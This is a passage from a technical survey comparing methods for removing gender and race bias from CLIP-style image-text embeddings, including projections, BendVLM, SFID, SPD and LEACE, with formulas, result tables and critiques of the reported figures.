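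Calibration worked much better, but only with pairs that named the classes, such as "a male celebrity with blond hair" and "a female celebrity with blond hair". With pairs that named only the attribute, the worst group in CelebA did far worse than with no correction. So the best results come from a matrix built for these classes. This works for a classifier with a known list of labels, but nobody can list a search engine's queries in advance.

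Calibration produced a smaller gain on CelebA with the larger ViT-L/14 encoder, raising worst-group accuracy from 72.8% to 76.1%. The published figures for the plain projection on Waterbirds with that encoder are identical to those for CelebA with ResNet-50, which looks like a copying error.

### Results for search and image generation

Chuang and colleagues ran ten search queries on FairFace, such as "a photo of a smart person", and computed MaxSkew over the top 1,000 results. They measured skew against equal shares rather than the dataset's own, so some of the age scores may just reflect the mix of ages in FairFace. With the ViT-B/32 encoder, the calibrated version halved average gender MaxSkew from 0.206 to 0.102, which means the favoured gender's share fell from about 61% to 55%. With ViT-L/14, gender MaxSkew barely changed, from 0.206 to 0.200. Race MaxSkew instead fell only slightly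 with ViT-B/32 (0.743 to 0.638) and much more with ViT-L/14 (0.768 to 0.461). The effect varied enough between encoders that a good result on one is weak evidence about another.

An image generator needs a single matrix that works for any prompt. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, Chuang and colleagues built it from pairs for 80 occupations and tested it on 20 others. They left out $P_0$ because they wanted to balance gender in the pictures rather than erase it. On the unseen occupations, the average distance between the "male" and "female" versions of a prompt fell from 0.54 to 0.16, so the matrix carried over to new prompts.

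The pictures changed much less. Their average distance from equal shares of men and women fell from 0.412 to 0.354, so the majority gender's average share fell from 79% to 75%. CLIP classified the gender in those pictures. When human annotators classified a smaller set, the share fell from 83% to 76%. Racial diversity also improved modestly. The generator produced no women for "carpenter" with or without the correction, perhaps because it had learned from its own training pictures to show carpenters as men regardless of the text embedding.

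### Dropping coordinates: CLIP-clip

Two earlier methods also applied a single correction to every query. Wang, Liu and Wang (2021), in *Are Gender-Neutral Queries Really Gender-Neutral?*, proposed CLIP-clip, which deletes individual coordinates of the embeddings. Unlike the prompt method, it needs images with gender labels, which they inferred from captions. For each coordinate $V_i$ they estimated its mutual information with the gender label $g$:

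$$I(V_i;g)=\text{KL}\big(P(V_i,g)\,\|\,P(V_i)\,P(g)\big)$$

A coordinate's score is zero if its value reveals nothing about gender, and it grows as the value reveals more. The researchers then deleted the 100 highest-scoring coordinates, out of 500 by their count, from both image and text embeddings.

Wang, Liu and Wang measured bias as the number of men minus the number of women in the top ten results, divided by the total of both and averaged over queries. On Flickr30K, this fell from 0.359 to 0.295, or from about 68% men to 65%. The share of queries with the right picture in the top ten fell from 93.6% to 91.3%. Because the measure is signed, queries that favour women can cancel out queries that favour men. On a separate set of Google Image results for 100 occupations, they instead averaged the absolute differences in similarity. This average fell by 42%, although the differences for "doctor"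 and "police officer" grew.

Deleting a coordinate is also an orthogonal projection, but there is no particular reason for gender to lie along that coordinate's axis. If the gender direction runs diagonally across two coordinates, deleting one leaves gender information in the other. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) makes this objection. Deleting more coordinates also makes search much less accurate. The correct image ranked first for 46.1% of COCO queries with 100 coordinates deleted, but for only 11.3% with 400 deleted. *FairCLIP* (2022) found that CLIP-clip, the coordinate-deletion method, was the only method in its comparison that did not reduce bias. *Evaluating the Fairness of Discriminative Foundation Models in Computer Vision* (2023) found that the shortened embeddings did worse on several tasks unrelated to gender.

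### Correcting the images instead: CLIP-Lite

Shrivastava, Selvaraju and colleagues (2021), in *CLIP-Lite*, found a gender subspace using text and removed it from image embeddings. To find the subspace, they filled templates such as "I am a [word]" with gendered words and applied principal component analysis. They used their own model, CLIP-Lite, a relative of CLIP trained on 118,000 captioned COCO images.

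For search, it makes surprisingly little difference which side gets the correction. An orthogonal projection $P$ is symmetric, so

$$(Pt)\cdot x=t\cdot(Px)$$

for any text $t$ and image $x$. The two options differ only through the rescaling to length one. In the doctor example, correcting the pictures instead of the query gives both a score of 0.8 instead of 0.866. The choice matters more when another program uses the image embeddings, since a correction to the text leaves the gender information in the images.

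Shrivastava and colleagues tested the correction on 16,225 COCO images of men and 6,601 of women. For each of 20 gendered sentences, they averaged the scores of the ten best matches from each group. Before the correction, images of men scored 0.085 for the male sentences and images of women scored 0.057; afterwards they scored 0.069 and 0.067. For the female sentences, images of women scored 0.089 and images of men 0.042 before the correction. Afterwards, images of men scored slightly higher, at 0.068 compared with 0.062 for images of women.

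Part of this result follows from the design, because the sentences came from the same set that had defined the subspace. Removing the subspace was bound to bring the male and female sentences' scores for any given picture closer together. For the same sentence, the scores of pictures of men and women also became about equal. This is better evidence, because it suggests that the text direction captured much of the gender difference in the images. The test shows that gendered words lost most of their effect, but it used sentences that name a gender, such as "I am a girl", and included no neutral query such as "a photo of a nurse".

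### Where a single text direction can fail

All these methods except CLIP-clip assume that a direction computed from some texts also fits others. Bolukbasi and colleagues' unequal word pairs cast doubt on this assumption. Gerych and colleagues doubt it too, so they compute a separate correction for each query. *Embedding Arithmetic* (2026) reports an experiment with image generators that supports this doubt. A gender vector taken from "Mechanic" alone left pictures of carpenters 96% male, and one from "Childcare Worker" left pictures of flight attendants 85% female. Vectors based on four varied concepts balanced the genders much better, and vectors based on ten gave more consistent results. A fixed direction may therefore be adequate if it comes from enough different examples, at least for occupations.

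The prompt method also relies on the gender direction in text matching the difference between pictures of women and men. If the two don't match, removing the text direction leaves part of that difference in the query, and the corrected query can still favor pictures of one gender.

If the man's picture in the doctor example moves from (0.5, 0.866) to (0.6, 0.8), it scores 0.8 after the correction while the woman's scores 0.866, so the query now favours women. Calibration doesn't solve this, because it makes the query equally similar to the *texts* "male doctor" and "female doctor" without using any pictures. This may be one reason both versions raised gender bias in some of Gerych and colleagues' later tests, though they lowered it in others.

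Finally, the projection may erase a gender that the user asked for, as *SANER* (2024) points out with the example "A photo of a female doctor". Bolukbasi and colleagues could leave "queen" unchanged because each word had its own vector, but a sentence embedding combines the gender and the occupation in a single vector. A search engine would have to recognize such queries and skip the correction. Gerych and colleagues consider this straightforward with a list of gendered words or a language model.

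## BendVLM: a separate correction for each query

Gerych and colleagues designed BendVLM because a single gender direction may not fit every query. In their example, the direction from "a picture of a male nurse" to "a picture of a female nurse" may differ from the direction from "a picture of a baby boy" to "a picture of a baby girl". This is plausible, since babies lack some visible signs of gender that adults have, such as beards. But they did not measure the angle between the two directions, so the example is a reason to try the method, not evidence for it.

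BendVLM has two steps. It first removes a gender direction found from the query's own wording, then adjusts the result using labelled images.

### Queries that nobody can list in advance

FairVLM, an earlier nonlinear method, needs a known list of classes and has to be refitted for each new list. The same is true of the calibrated projection when it performs best.

BendVLM is designed for a setting that Gerych and colleagues call online and open-set. Queries come one at a time, and the developer doesn't know which concepts they will mention or which images people will search. The developer has only the model and a reference set, whose images have labels for gender or race but no captions or occupation labels.

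### Fairness among the relevant pictures

The goal is class-conditional fairness. Take a class $c$, such as nurses, and a text embedding $z$ for it. The embedding is class-conditionally fair if, for every pair of groups $a_i$ and $a_j$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[d(x,z)\mid a_i,c\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[d(x,z)\mid a_j,c\big]$$

where $x$ is an image embedding and $d$ is the cosine distance, one minus the cosine similarity. The text for "nurse" must be as close, on average, to pictures of male nurses as to pictures of female nurses. Pictures of other people don't count. Equal opportunity has the same restriction to people for whom the positive answer is correct, but it compares decisions instead of average similarities.

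Two groups can have the same average score and still rank differently in the results. If images of two male nurses score 0.80 and 0.90 and images of two female nurses score 0.84 and 0.86, both averages are 0.85, but the men rank first and last.

For two genders, with $\mu_M$ and $\mu_F$ now the average embeddings of only the relevant pictures of men and of women, the condition becomes

$$z\cdot(\mu_M-\mu_F)=0$$

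so the text embedding has to be at right angles to the difference between the two averages.

### The text step

A small language model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, rewrites the query once for each gender. Its instructions ask for no other change and include "An image of a carpenter" as an example. If the query is $t$ and the rewritten versions are $t_M$ and $t_F$, BendVLM computes the differences

$$a_M=T(t_M)-T(t),\qquad a_F=T(t_F)-T(t)$$

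and makes them columns of a matrix $A$. It then applies the fixed method's projection formula, with this $A$, to $T(t)$.

The result, $z'$, is at right angles to both differences, so it has the same dot product with "male nurse", "female nurse" and plain "nurse".

Using differences largely keeps the projection from also deleting the occupation, because most of "nurse" cancels in the subtraction. However, Gerych and colleagues also add the embeddings of generic prompts, such as "a picture of a man" and "a picture of a woman", as columns to make the estimate less noisy. These are whole embeddings rather than differences, so the projection may again delete whatever the two prompts share.

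The text step also can't guarantee class-conditional fairness, because it uses no images. In Gerych and colleagues' illustration for "doctor", this step reduces the gap between the average distances to images of male and female doctors from 0.10 to 0.05, and the image step removes the rest.

### The image step

The reference set has no occupation labels, so BendVLM treats the 100 images of each gender that are most similar to $z'$ as the relevant ones and averages their embeddings. It then looks for the vector of length one that is closest to $z'$ and equally similar to both averages. For two groups the solution is

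$$z^*=\frac{z'+\lambda(\mu_M-\mu_F)}{\|z'+\lambda(\mu_M-\mu_F)\|},\qquad \lambda=\frac{\mu_M\cdot z'-\mu_F\cdot z'}{2\,\mu_M\cdot\mu_F-\mu_M\cdot\mu_M-\mu_F\cdot\mu_F}$$

The denominator of $\lambda$ is $-\|\mu_M-\mu_F\|^2$, so adding $\lambda(\mu_M-\mu_F)$ subtracts from $z'$ its component along $\mu_M-\mu_F$. The image step is therefore another orthogonal projection. Gerych and colleagues describe BendVLM as nonlinear, which is true only because the prompts and reference images change with the query. Once these are chosen, each step is the same linear operation as before, apart from the rescaling.

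In the doctor example from the previous section, the query starts at (0.6, 0.8) and the male doctor's picture is at (0.5, 0.866). Suppose the female doctor's picture is now at (−0.3, 0.954), so that the two pictures are no longer mirror images. The original query scores 0.993 for the man and 0.583 for the woman. The text step moves the query to (0, 1), which scores 0.866 for the man and 0.954 for the woman, so the query now favours women. For the image step,

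$$\mu_M-\mu_F=(0.8,\,-0.088),\qquad \lambda=\frac{0.866-0.954}{-0.648}\approx 0.136$$

The new query is about (0.109, 0.988) before rescaling and (0.109, 0.994) after it. Both pictures now score 0.915.

The final query has a small component in the male direction, even though the text step removed that component. The image step generally adds some of it back unless the text and image directions are at right angles. This is intended, because the goal is equal similarity to pictures of men and women, but a text-only test could still detect a gender lean in a successfully corrected query.

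Gerych and colleagues use a numerical solver when there are more than two groups. The solver isn't strictly necessary, because the same argument gives a projection that removes all the differences between group averages at once.

The choice of 100 images per group has two weaknesses. First, the "relevant" FairFace images for "nurse" are just the faces that CLIP places nearest to the word, whatever those people do for a living. Second, if two groups have similarly distributed scores, the top 100 of the larger group will score higher on average because there are more people to choose from. Equalizing the two averages then slightly lowers the larger group's scores and pushes the results towards showing both groups equally instead of in proportion to their shares of the dataset.

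### Results on "criminal", "terrorist" and similar queries

Gerych and colleagues tested BendVLM on 25 negative phrases from So-B-IT, including "burglar", "terrorist" and "insane person", each placed in the template "A photo of a ...". They used half of each dataset as the reference set and ran the searches on the other half. The table shows the average KL divergence, where lower is better.

| Attribute and dataset | Encoder | Plain CLIP | Plain projection | Calibrated projection | BendVLM |
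|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, UTKFace | ViT-B/16 | 0.120 | 0.191 | 0.254 | 0.008 |
| Gender, UTKFace | ViT-L/14 | 0.029 | 0.043 | 0.030 | 0.004 |
| Gender, FairFace | ViT-B/16 | 0.133 | 0.340 | 0.426 | 0.006 |
| Gender, FairFace | ViT-L/14 | 0.094 | 0.033 | 0.041 | 0.006 |
| Gender, CelebA | ViT-B/16 | 0.436 | 0.106 | 0.133 | 0.014 |
| Gender, CelebA | ViT-L/14 | 0.335 | 0.059 | 0.041 | 0.026 |
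| Race, UTKFace | ViT-B/16 | 0.114 | 0.259 | 0.251 | 0.041 |
| Race, UTKFace | ViT-L/14 | 0.107 | 0.182 | 0.196 | 0.047 |
| Race, FairFace | ViT-B/16 | 0.234 | 0.305 | 0.292 | 0.084 |
| Race, FairFace | ViT-L/14 | 0.223 | 0.197 | 0.209 | 0.069 |

The plain fixed projection made the results more skewed than no correction in six of the ten rows. On FairFace with ViT-B/16, it raised gender MaxSkew from 0.338 to 0.520, which means the favoured gender went from about 40% above its share of the dataset to about 68% above it. BendVLM reduced this excess to 8%.

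The published scores don't show which gender gained, so the projection may have strengthened the original lean or overshot toward the other gender. A mismatch between the text and image directions, as in the doctor example, could explain an overshoot. The outcome clearly depends on the encoder, since both fixed versions helped on FairFace with ViT-L/14. It probably also depends on the queries. The calibrated version lowered gender MaxSkew on FairFace with ViT-L/14 from 0.300 to 0.166 here, but Chuang and colleagues saw almost no change with the same encoder and dataset using queries such as "a photo of a smart person".

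BendVLM had the lowest KL divergence in every row, though its lead over the calibrated projection on CelebA with ViT-L/14 was small. It corrected race less thoroughly than gender. On FairFace with ViT-B/16, the most favoured race still had about 1.7 times its share of the dataset, compared with 2.2 times for plain CLIP.

*Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (An, Jang and colleagues, 2026) provides some outside confirmation from running BendVLM on a gender-balanced part of FairFace. Gender MaxSkew fell from 0.325 to 0.091 for the same 25 phrases and from 0.335 to 0.102 for occupations, and it roughly halved for adjectives and activities. The occupation result matters because occupations are ordinary search terms, unlike phrases such as "lawless person".

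An and colleagues also list scores for the fixed projection. It beat plain CLIP on adjectives and activities but did slightly worse on occupations. Their figure for the negative phrases, 0.520, is identical to Gerych and colleagues' figure, and they do not mark it as reproduced, so it is best not to count it as a second measurement. The fixed projection's worst failure on FairFace therefore comes from one set of experiments with mostly criminal labels, and it does not show that the method fails on every kind of query.

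### Hair colour, and where the improvement comes from

To test whether debiasing damages the search, Gerych and colleagues used four queries about hair colour, such as "A photo of a celebrity with blond hair", on CelebA, which has hair-colour labels. Negative phrases can't be used for this test because they have no correct answers in a face dataset. The researchers also ran each step of BendVLM alone.

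| Correction | KL, ViT-B/16 | Worst-group AUC, ViT-B/16 | KL, ViT-L/14 | Worst-group AUC, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.140 | 0.701 | 0.118 | 0.761 |
| Plain projection | 0.071 | 0.775 | 0.146 | 0.807 |
| Calibrated projection | 0.059 | 0.774 | 0.067 | 0.803 |
| BendVLM, text step only | 0.094 | 0.772 | 0.102 | 0.796 |
| BendVLM, image step only | 0.036 | 0.700 | 0.021 | 0.754 |
| BendVLM, both steps | 0.016 | 0.772 | 0.011 | 0.802 |

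The text step improves accuracy, and the image step accounts for most of the reduction in bias. But the fixed projections improve accuracy just as much without a language model. The text step alone left more bias than either fixed projection with ViT-B/16, and more than the calibrated one with ViT-L/14. This is some evidence against the idea that motivated BendVLM, because if "nurse" and "baby" need different text directions, a direction made for each query should work better than a fixed one.

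Four queries that differ only in hair colour are a weak test of that idea, because their gender directions may well be nearly the same. Still, the results suggest that BendVLM's advantage comes mainly from using images. Gerych, Parent and colleagues (2026), in *Wring Out the Bias*, later found that directions from images debias better than directions from text. A useful further comparison would apply one image direction, taken from the whole reference set, to every query, to show whether choosing the 100 nearest images matters.

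The KL scores alone are not enough to judge a method. DebiasCLIP, the fine-tuned model from the So-B-IT audit, had a KL of 0.066 with ViT-B/16, about as good as the fixed projections', but its worst-group AUC was 0.507, barely better than random order.

The hair-colour KL scores also need careful interpretation because blond men are rare in CelebA, so matching the dataset's shares of men and women can require returning men with other hair colours. Worst-group AUC would not reflect this, because it ranks men only against men and women only against women.

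BendVLM had less favourable results in an independent classification test by Wu and Cai (2025), reported in *SegDebias*. Used with ViT-L/14 to classify CelebA faces as blond or dark-haired, it lowered worst-group accuracy from 72.8% to 70.9% and average accuracy from 87.6% to 84.2%. On Waterbirds, it raised worst-group accuracy from 45.3% to 64.3%. The calibrated fixed projection had higher worst-group accuracy than BendVLM on both datasets, with 76.1% on CelebA and 68.8% on Waterbirds.

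This is consistent with the higher AUC, because AUC is computed for one query at a time, whereas a classifier compares the scores of two texts, "blond hair" and "dark hair". BendVLM moves each text's embedding separately, and neither step preserves the boundary between them. For a short, known list of classes, the calibrated projection seems better.

BendVLM also works on FLAVA, another model with a joint embedding space. For the negative phrases on CelebA, KL fell from 0.636 to 0.040. For hair colour, KL fell from 0.070 to 0.030 but MaxSkew rose from 0.164 to 0.213. KL can fall while MaxSkew rises if the results switch to over-representing the smaller group, because the same surplus is larger relative to that group's share.

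### Captions for faces

Gerych and colleagues also applied BendVLM to ClipCap, a program that writes a caption from a single CLIP image embedding. They picked 20 pictures whose captions were clearly harmful, mostly about crime or injury. After the correction, they judged 6 captions less harmful, 3 more harmful and 11 equally harmful.

Some of the changes that counted as less harmful are odd. A caption about a person with a rare genetic condition became "a woman eats a slice of cake", and one about a person arrested by police became one about a person who died after being hit by a car. In all three cases where the caption became more harmful, a charge of drunk driving or something similar turned into a murder charge. Because the pictures were chosen for their bad captions, almost any disturbance of the embeddings might have improved a few of them. A comparison with random changes of the same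 size would have shown how much of the improvement was due to debiasing.

A larger test used 1,600 FairFace pictures whose captions contained words such as "murder", "homeless" or "prison". The test used CLIP itself to score the negative sentiment of the captions. After the correction, the average score fell for all seven race groups, and the gap between the highest and lowest groups shrank from 0.161 to 0.095. But the highest group's score was still about 1.33 times the lowest group's (0.656 against 0.495 before, 0.385 against 0.290 after), because the captions became less negative by about the same proportion across groups. The selection problem applies here too, since every picture started with a negative caption.

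ClipCap was one of the few captioning programs that BendVLM could work with, because most others use many embeddings per image, one for each patch. *GGSS* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapted ten test-time debiasing methods to models with patch embeddings and found that methods from the CLIP era could do worse than no correction.

### What BendVLM needs in practice

The main results somewhat overstate how well BendVLM works, because the reference images and the searched images are halves of the same dataset. Gerych and colleagues checked this by using FairFace as the reference set for hair-colour searches in CelebA. KL rose from 0.016 to 0.046 with ViT-B/16 and from 0.011 to 0.036 with ViT-L/14, but both values are still lower than for either fixed projection. So the correction still works with reference images from a different dataset, at least when both datasets contain faces.

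BendVLM could work less well on pictures of street scenes or workplaces. Lian and colleagues found that several methods trained on labelled faces did poorly on full-body photographs with varied backgrounds. They did not test BendVLM, but it has a similar weakness because a reference set of cropped faces contains no uniforms or hospital wards, which may be what makes a picture match "nurse".

The reference set also needs attribute labels. Gerych and colleagues suggest that CLIP could supply them by classifying the images, which would save labour but build CLIP's mistakes into the correction. The operator also has to decide beforehand which attributes to correct, a limitation that Wu and Cai criticize. Correcting one attribute doesn't prevent bias in the others, and in one of Gerych and colleagues' tests racial bias rose after BendVLM removed gender.

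Finally, every new query requires a call to a language model with seven billion parameters. This computation is probably the easiest to reduce. Gerych and colleagues note that a simple program could insert "male" and "female" before the subject of the query, and a search engine could store the corrections for common queries. The quality of the language model may also not matter much. Lian and colleagues, who also use a language model to write group-specific versions of each query, got a gender MaxSkew of 0.118 to 0.120 on Flickr30K with three models. All three were large, so the result doesn't show how small the model could be.

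## SFID and SPD: how many directions carry gender, race and age

In a search, BendVLM changes only the query, so a linear probe can still detect gender in the image embeddings. SFID and SPD correct both image and text embeddings, using a fixed operation learned once from labelled examples. SFID overwrites individual coordinates of the embedding, whereas SPD projects out directions that may involve all the coordinates.

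### SFID: overwriting the most predictive coordinates

Jung, Jang and Wang (2024), in *A Unified Debiasing Approach for Vision-Language Models across Modalities and Tasks*, wanted one method for search, classification, captioning and image generation. CLIP-clip doesn't suit all of these, because it shortens the embedding and a caption writer needs an input of fixed length. SFID (Selective Feature Imputation for Debiasing) keeps the length by filling the gaps with neutral values:

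1. Train a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to predict gender from embeddings. Jung and colleagues used 20,000 FairFace pictures for the image encoder and 20,000 short biographies for the text encoder.
2. Rank the coordinates by how much the forest relies on them and select the top $k$. The paper uses 50, out of 512 for CLIP with ViT-B/32.
3. Run the forest on 10,000 further examples, keep those it classifies with a confidence of at most 0.7, and average their embeddings.
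4. In every new embedding, overwrite the selected coordinates with their values in this average.

SFID assumes that an example whose gender the forest can't determine has neutral values in the coordinates that matter. In a single test on XVLM, another image-text model, the right picture came first for 81.4% of captions without correction, 73.8% with neutral values and 71.6% with zeros. Skew fell from 0.446 to 0.041 in that test. Over ten subsets of the data, it fell only from 0.236 to 0.203, so the single test makes SFID look much better on XVLM than it usually is.

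A forest can also sort examples into more than two groups. Jung and colleagues trained one on FairFace's seven race groups and tested the correction on FACET, which has labels for skin tone rather than race. With ViT-B/32, the largest accuracy gap between skin tones for any occupation fell from 44.6 to 32.7 points, but the average gap over all occupations barely changed (13.5 to 13.3).

### Do gender and race have their own coordinates?

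SFID works best if each attribute has its own coordinates, these are the same in every dataset, and they hold most of the information about the attribute. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, CVPR 2026) tests all three assumptions. It uses the top 100 coordinates, the default in SFID's published code, instead of 50.

On FairFace, the top 100 coordinates for gender and the top 100 for race shared 37. Gender and age shared 31, and race and age shared 20. Two random sets of 100 out of 512 would share about 19.5 on average, so the overlap between race and age is no more than expected by chance, while the overlap between gender and race is almost twice that. Overwriting the gender coordinates therefore also overwrites many that help to predict race.

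FairFace and FACET shared 40 of their top 100 gender coordinates and 24 of their top 50. This overlap is well above chance, but more than half of the coordinates differ in each case. Some of the difference may not come from the datasets, because a random forest's ranking can be unstable when several coordinates carry similar information. Comparing rankings from two random halves of FairFace would have shown how unstable they are, but Zhao and colleagues do not report this comparison.

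The clearest result, which concerns the third assumption, is that a linear probe predicted gender almost as accurately after SFID (94.0%) as before it (94.7%). Jung and colleagues had reported that SFID makes gender very hard to classify, but they illustrated this with the two most important coordinates, which SFID sets to the same values in every embedding. Those coordinates can't be used to predict gender after SFID, but a new probe uses the coordinates that SFID doesn't change.

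### SPD: removing directions one after another

SPD (Subspace Projection Debiasing) finds its directions with iterative nullspace projection, or INLP, which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, developed for word and sentence vectors. Each round trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute, removes the directions that the classifier uses, and passes the result to the next round. In round $t$, let the rows of $U^{(t)}$ be perpendicular vectors of length one that span the classifier's weight vectors. Every embedding then becomes

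$$x^{(t+1)}=\big(I-U^{(t)\top}U^{(t)}\big)\,x^{(t)}$$

The rounds continue until a new classifier does no better than chance, or until the user has removed a chosen number of directions, $r$. If $U$ contains all the removed directions and $\bar x_{\text{low}}$ is the average embedding of examples that a random forest finds hard to classify, the final correction is

$$x''=x-U^\top Ux+U^\top U\,\bar x_{\text{low}}$$

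The middle term removes each embedding's own component in the subspace, and the last term adds back the same neutral component to every embedding. This shared component can't help a probe distinguish women from men, but it can change a classification because it may raise one class's score more than another's. In Zhao and colleagues' tests on FACET, adding the neutral component raised accuracy by 0.3 to 1.3 points and had almost no effect on bias.

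The table shows how accurately new linear probes predicted each attribute from corrected FairFace embeddings, in percent.

| Correction | Gender | Race | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7 | 71.4 | 60.2 |
| SFID against gender | 94.0 | 71.3 | 59.9 |
| SPD against gender, $r=1$ | 92.9 | 71.4 | 60.2 |
| SPD against gender, $r=5$ | 67.7 | 71.5 | 60.1 |
| SPD against gender, $r=10$ | 59.3 | 71.5 | 59.8 |
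| SPD against race, $r=5$ | 94.7 | 27.5 | 59.9 |
| SPD against race, $r=10$ | 68.3 | 19.1 | 47.5 |
| SPD against age, $r=5$ | 94.0 | 69.6 | 30.0 |
| SPD against age, $r=10$ | 55.5 | 30.8 | 29.6 |
| Random guessing | 50.0 | 14.3 | 11.1 |

SPD removes far more gender information than SFID. Removing gender hardly affects race or age, but removing race or age also removes gender information. The gender probe's score falls to 68.3% after removing ten race directions and to 55.5% after removing ten age directions, which is lower than after removing ten gender directions. Zhao and colleagues conclude that later directions are more entangled with other attributes, and they use $r=5$ for everything else.

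The number of directions removed may also explain some of the damage. A single round produces up to seven directions for race and nine for age, so stopping at one or five directions uses only part of a round. Zhao and colleagues do not explain how they chose that part. If $r$ counted rounds instead, the corrections for race and age would have removed many more directions than the correction for gender.

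### Why one direction can be enough

Zhao and colleagues take the small effect of the first direction as evidence that gender is spread over many directions, but *LEACE* (2023) shows that this does not follow. It proves that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess if and only if all groups have the same average embedding. A linear classifier's average score for a group equals its score at the group's average embedding, so groups with the same average embedding also have the same average score. No choice of weights can then lower the classifier's loss below that of a constant guess, provided the loss is convex, as the usual ones are.

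For two groups, removing the single direction $\delta=\mu_F-\mu_M$, the difference between their averages, is therefore enough. Race needs at most six directions, and age needs at most eight.

INLP needs more directions because it removes the one a classifier uses, which is usually not $\delta$. A good classifier gives more weight to directions in which the embeddings vary little within each group, since a small difference is more informative there. Consider an invented two-dimensional example with two equally large, bell-shaped groups whose averages differ by (3, 1). The variance within each group is 9 along the first axis and 1 along the second. The best linear classifier uses the direction (1, 3) and is right 76% of the time. Removing that direction leaves 80% of the distance between the averages, and a new classifier is still right 67% of the time. Removing (3, 1) instead lowers accuracy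 to 50% in one step.

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) confirmed this on word vectors. A single projection along the difference between the averages achieved what INLP needed 10 to 15 rounds to do, and it changed the words' nearest neighbours less. INLP scored better on some tests of bias and word similarity, but adding random projections to the single one produced the same gains, so they had little to do with gender.

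*LEACE* goes further and finds the correction that achieves equal averages with the smallest change to the embeddings, measured by average squared distance. For two groups, with $\mu$ as the overall average and $\Sigma$ as the covariance matrix of the embeddings, its formula simplifies to

$$r(x)=x-\frac{w\cdot(x-\mu)}{w\cdot\delta}\,\delta,\qquad w=\Sigma^{-1}\delta$$

The vector $w$ is the direction that a good linear classifier would use. LEACE uses it to measure how far an embedding leans towards one group, then moves the embedding along $\delta$ to compensate. This is an oblique projection, because the two directions differ. INLP uses the classifier's direction for both measuring and moving, and the single projection uses $\delta$ for both. To remove information about 18 parts of speech from the language model BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 and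 still did not fully succeed.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested LEACE on CLIP and three other image encoders, using 85 pairs of CelebA attributes. After LEACE removed one direction, linear classifiers averaged an AUC of 0.54 to 0.55 on new images, close to the 0.5 of random guessing. The small remainder arises because LEACE's guarantee covers only the data used to compute the correction. The paper used CLIP embeddings from just before the projection into the joint space, so the result may not carry over exactly to search. The result is still good evidence that CLIP's linear information about a two-valued attribute lies almost entirely along one direction.

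INLP can also target finer categories than race. Mohsin, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *IndicFairFace*, used it to remove information about which Indian state or territory a person comes from, because searches for "Indian person" returned faces from a few states far more often than from others. They report that variance between states in similarity to such queries fell by about 37%, while accuracy on other tasks fell by less than 1.5%. These results call for caution because some of the published reductions in a distance measure exceed 400%, and a distance can't fall by more than 100%.

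### What linear erasure leaves behind

A nonlinear classifier can still detect an attribute after the group averages have been made equal. In He and colleagues' test, small neural networks still reached an average AUC of 0.86 to 0.90 after LEACE. Ravfogel and colleagues found the same with word vectors. INLP reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting a word's gender lean from 100% to 49.3%, but a network with one hidden layer was still right 85.0% of the time. *LEACE* conjectures that no method can block every nonlinear classifier without damaging the embeddings, unless it uses detailed knowledge of how the data arose.

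In 2019, Gonen and Goldberg recovered gender information from word vectors that Bolukbasi and colleagues' method had corrected. This does not contradict LEACE's guarantee, because Bolukbasi and colleagues had computed their gender direction from word pairs, not from the averages of the groups being tested. Gonen and Goldberg also tested vectors trained to keep gender in one coordinate. After they dropped that coordinate, a classifier could still predict the original gender lean of 96.5% of the words.

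Their explanation is that a gender direction measures a word's gender association but doesn't determine it, so removing the direction leaves most distances between neutral words unchanged. INLP almost completely eliminates the two gender clusters, but the correlation between a profession's original gender lean and that of its neighbours only falls from 0.85 to 0.73. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that some of this correlation may be harmless, because "chemist" should be close to other scientific words whatever their original lean.

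### Similar search results despite very different probe scores

If probe accuracy were a good guide to stereotypes, SPD should easily beat SFID in practice. The table compares the two methods on CLIP ViT-B/32, except in the last row, which uses the image generator Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL).

| Measure | No correction | SFID | SPD, $r=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACET, gender gap (points) | 11.60 ± 0.93 | 10.15 ± 0.85 | 9.94 ± 0.76 |
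| FACET, accuracy (%) | 52.2 | 52.1 | 51.3 |
| Flickr30K, MaxSkew of top 100 | 0.172 ± 0.099 | 0.074 ± 0.062 | 0.070 ± 0.057 |
| Flickr30K, right picture first (%) | 58.9 | 58.5 | 59.7 |
| SDXL, majority gender's share (%) | 83.3 | 81.6 | 78.7 |

On Flickr30K, both methods reduce the favoured gender's share of the results from about 59% to 54%. The differences between SFID and SPD on FACET and Flickr30K are much smaller than the error ranges. SPD also scored slightly better with CLIP ResNet-50 and XVLM, so it may have a small real advantage. But the scores for SFID and for no correction match Jung and colleagues' earlier results to the last digit, so Zhao and colleagues probably copied them instead of rerunning the tests under the same conditions. In that case, the SFID scores here also come from overwriting 50 coordinates, while the probe test overwrote 100.

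Both papers call the FACET measure a demographic parity gap, but the published scores are too high to come from the formula they give. Each gender's shares of the 52 predicted occupations add up to 1, so the absolute differences between the genders add up to at most 2, and their average can't exceed about 3.8 percentage points. The scores are probably average differences in accuracy between the genders within each occupation, as Jung and colleagues describe them in words, which would make them equal opportunity gaps.

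For SDXL, both papers generated ten pictures for each of 83 occupations and averaged the majority gender's share across occupations. A generator equally likely to show a man or a woman would still score about 62%, because ten pictures usually don't split evenly. SPD lowers the score from 83.3% to 78.7%, which removes about a fifth of the excess over 62%.

SFID leaves gender almost perfectly detectable and SPD removes much of the gender information, yet search results on Flickr30K are about equally balanced after both. A neutral text's lean toward one gender depends on only part of the difference between the groups' average embeddings, and SFID can shrink that part while leaving the averages far enough apart for a probe to detect gender. A high or low probe score is therefore poor evidence of whether a search for "nurse" will favor one gender.

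### Is it necessary to erase the attribute?

Search results can apparently be balanced without changing the image embeddings, as BendVLM did. Haghighatkhah and colleagues describe another option, which is to rotate the embeddings until the gender and occupation subspaces are at right angles. This preserves both kinds of information and removes only the link between them, but someone has to specify which link to remove.

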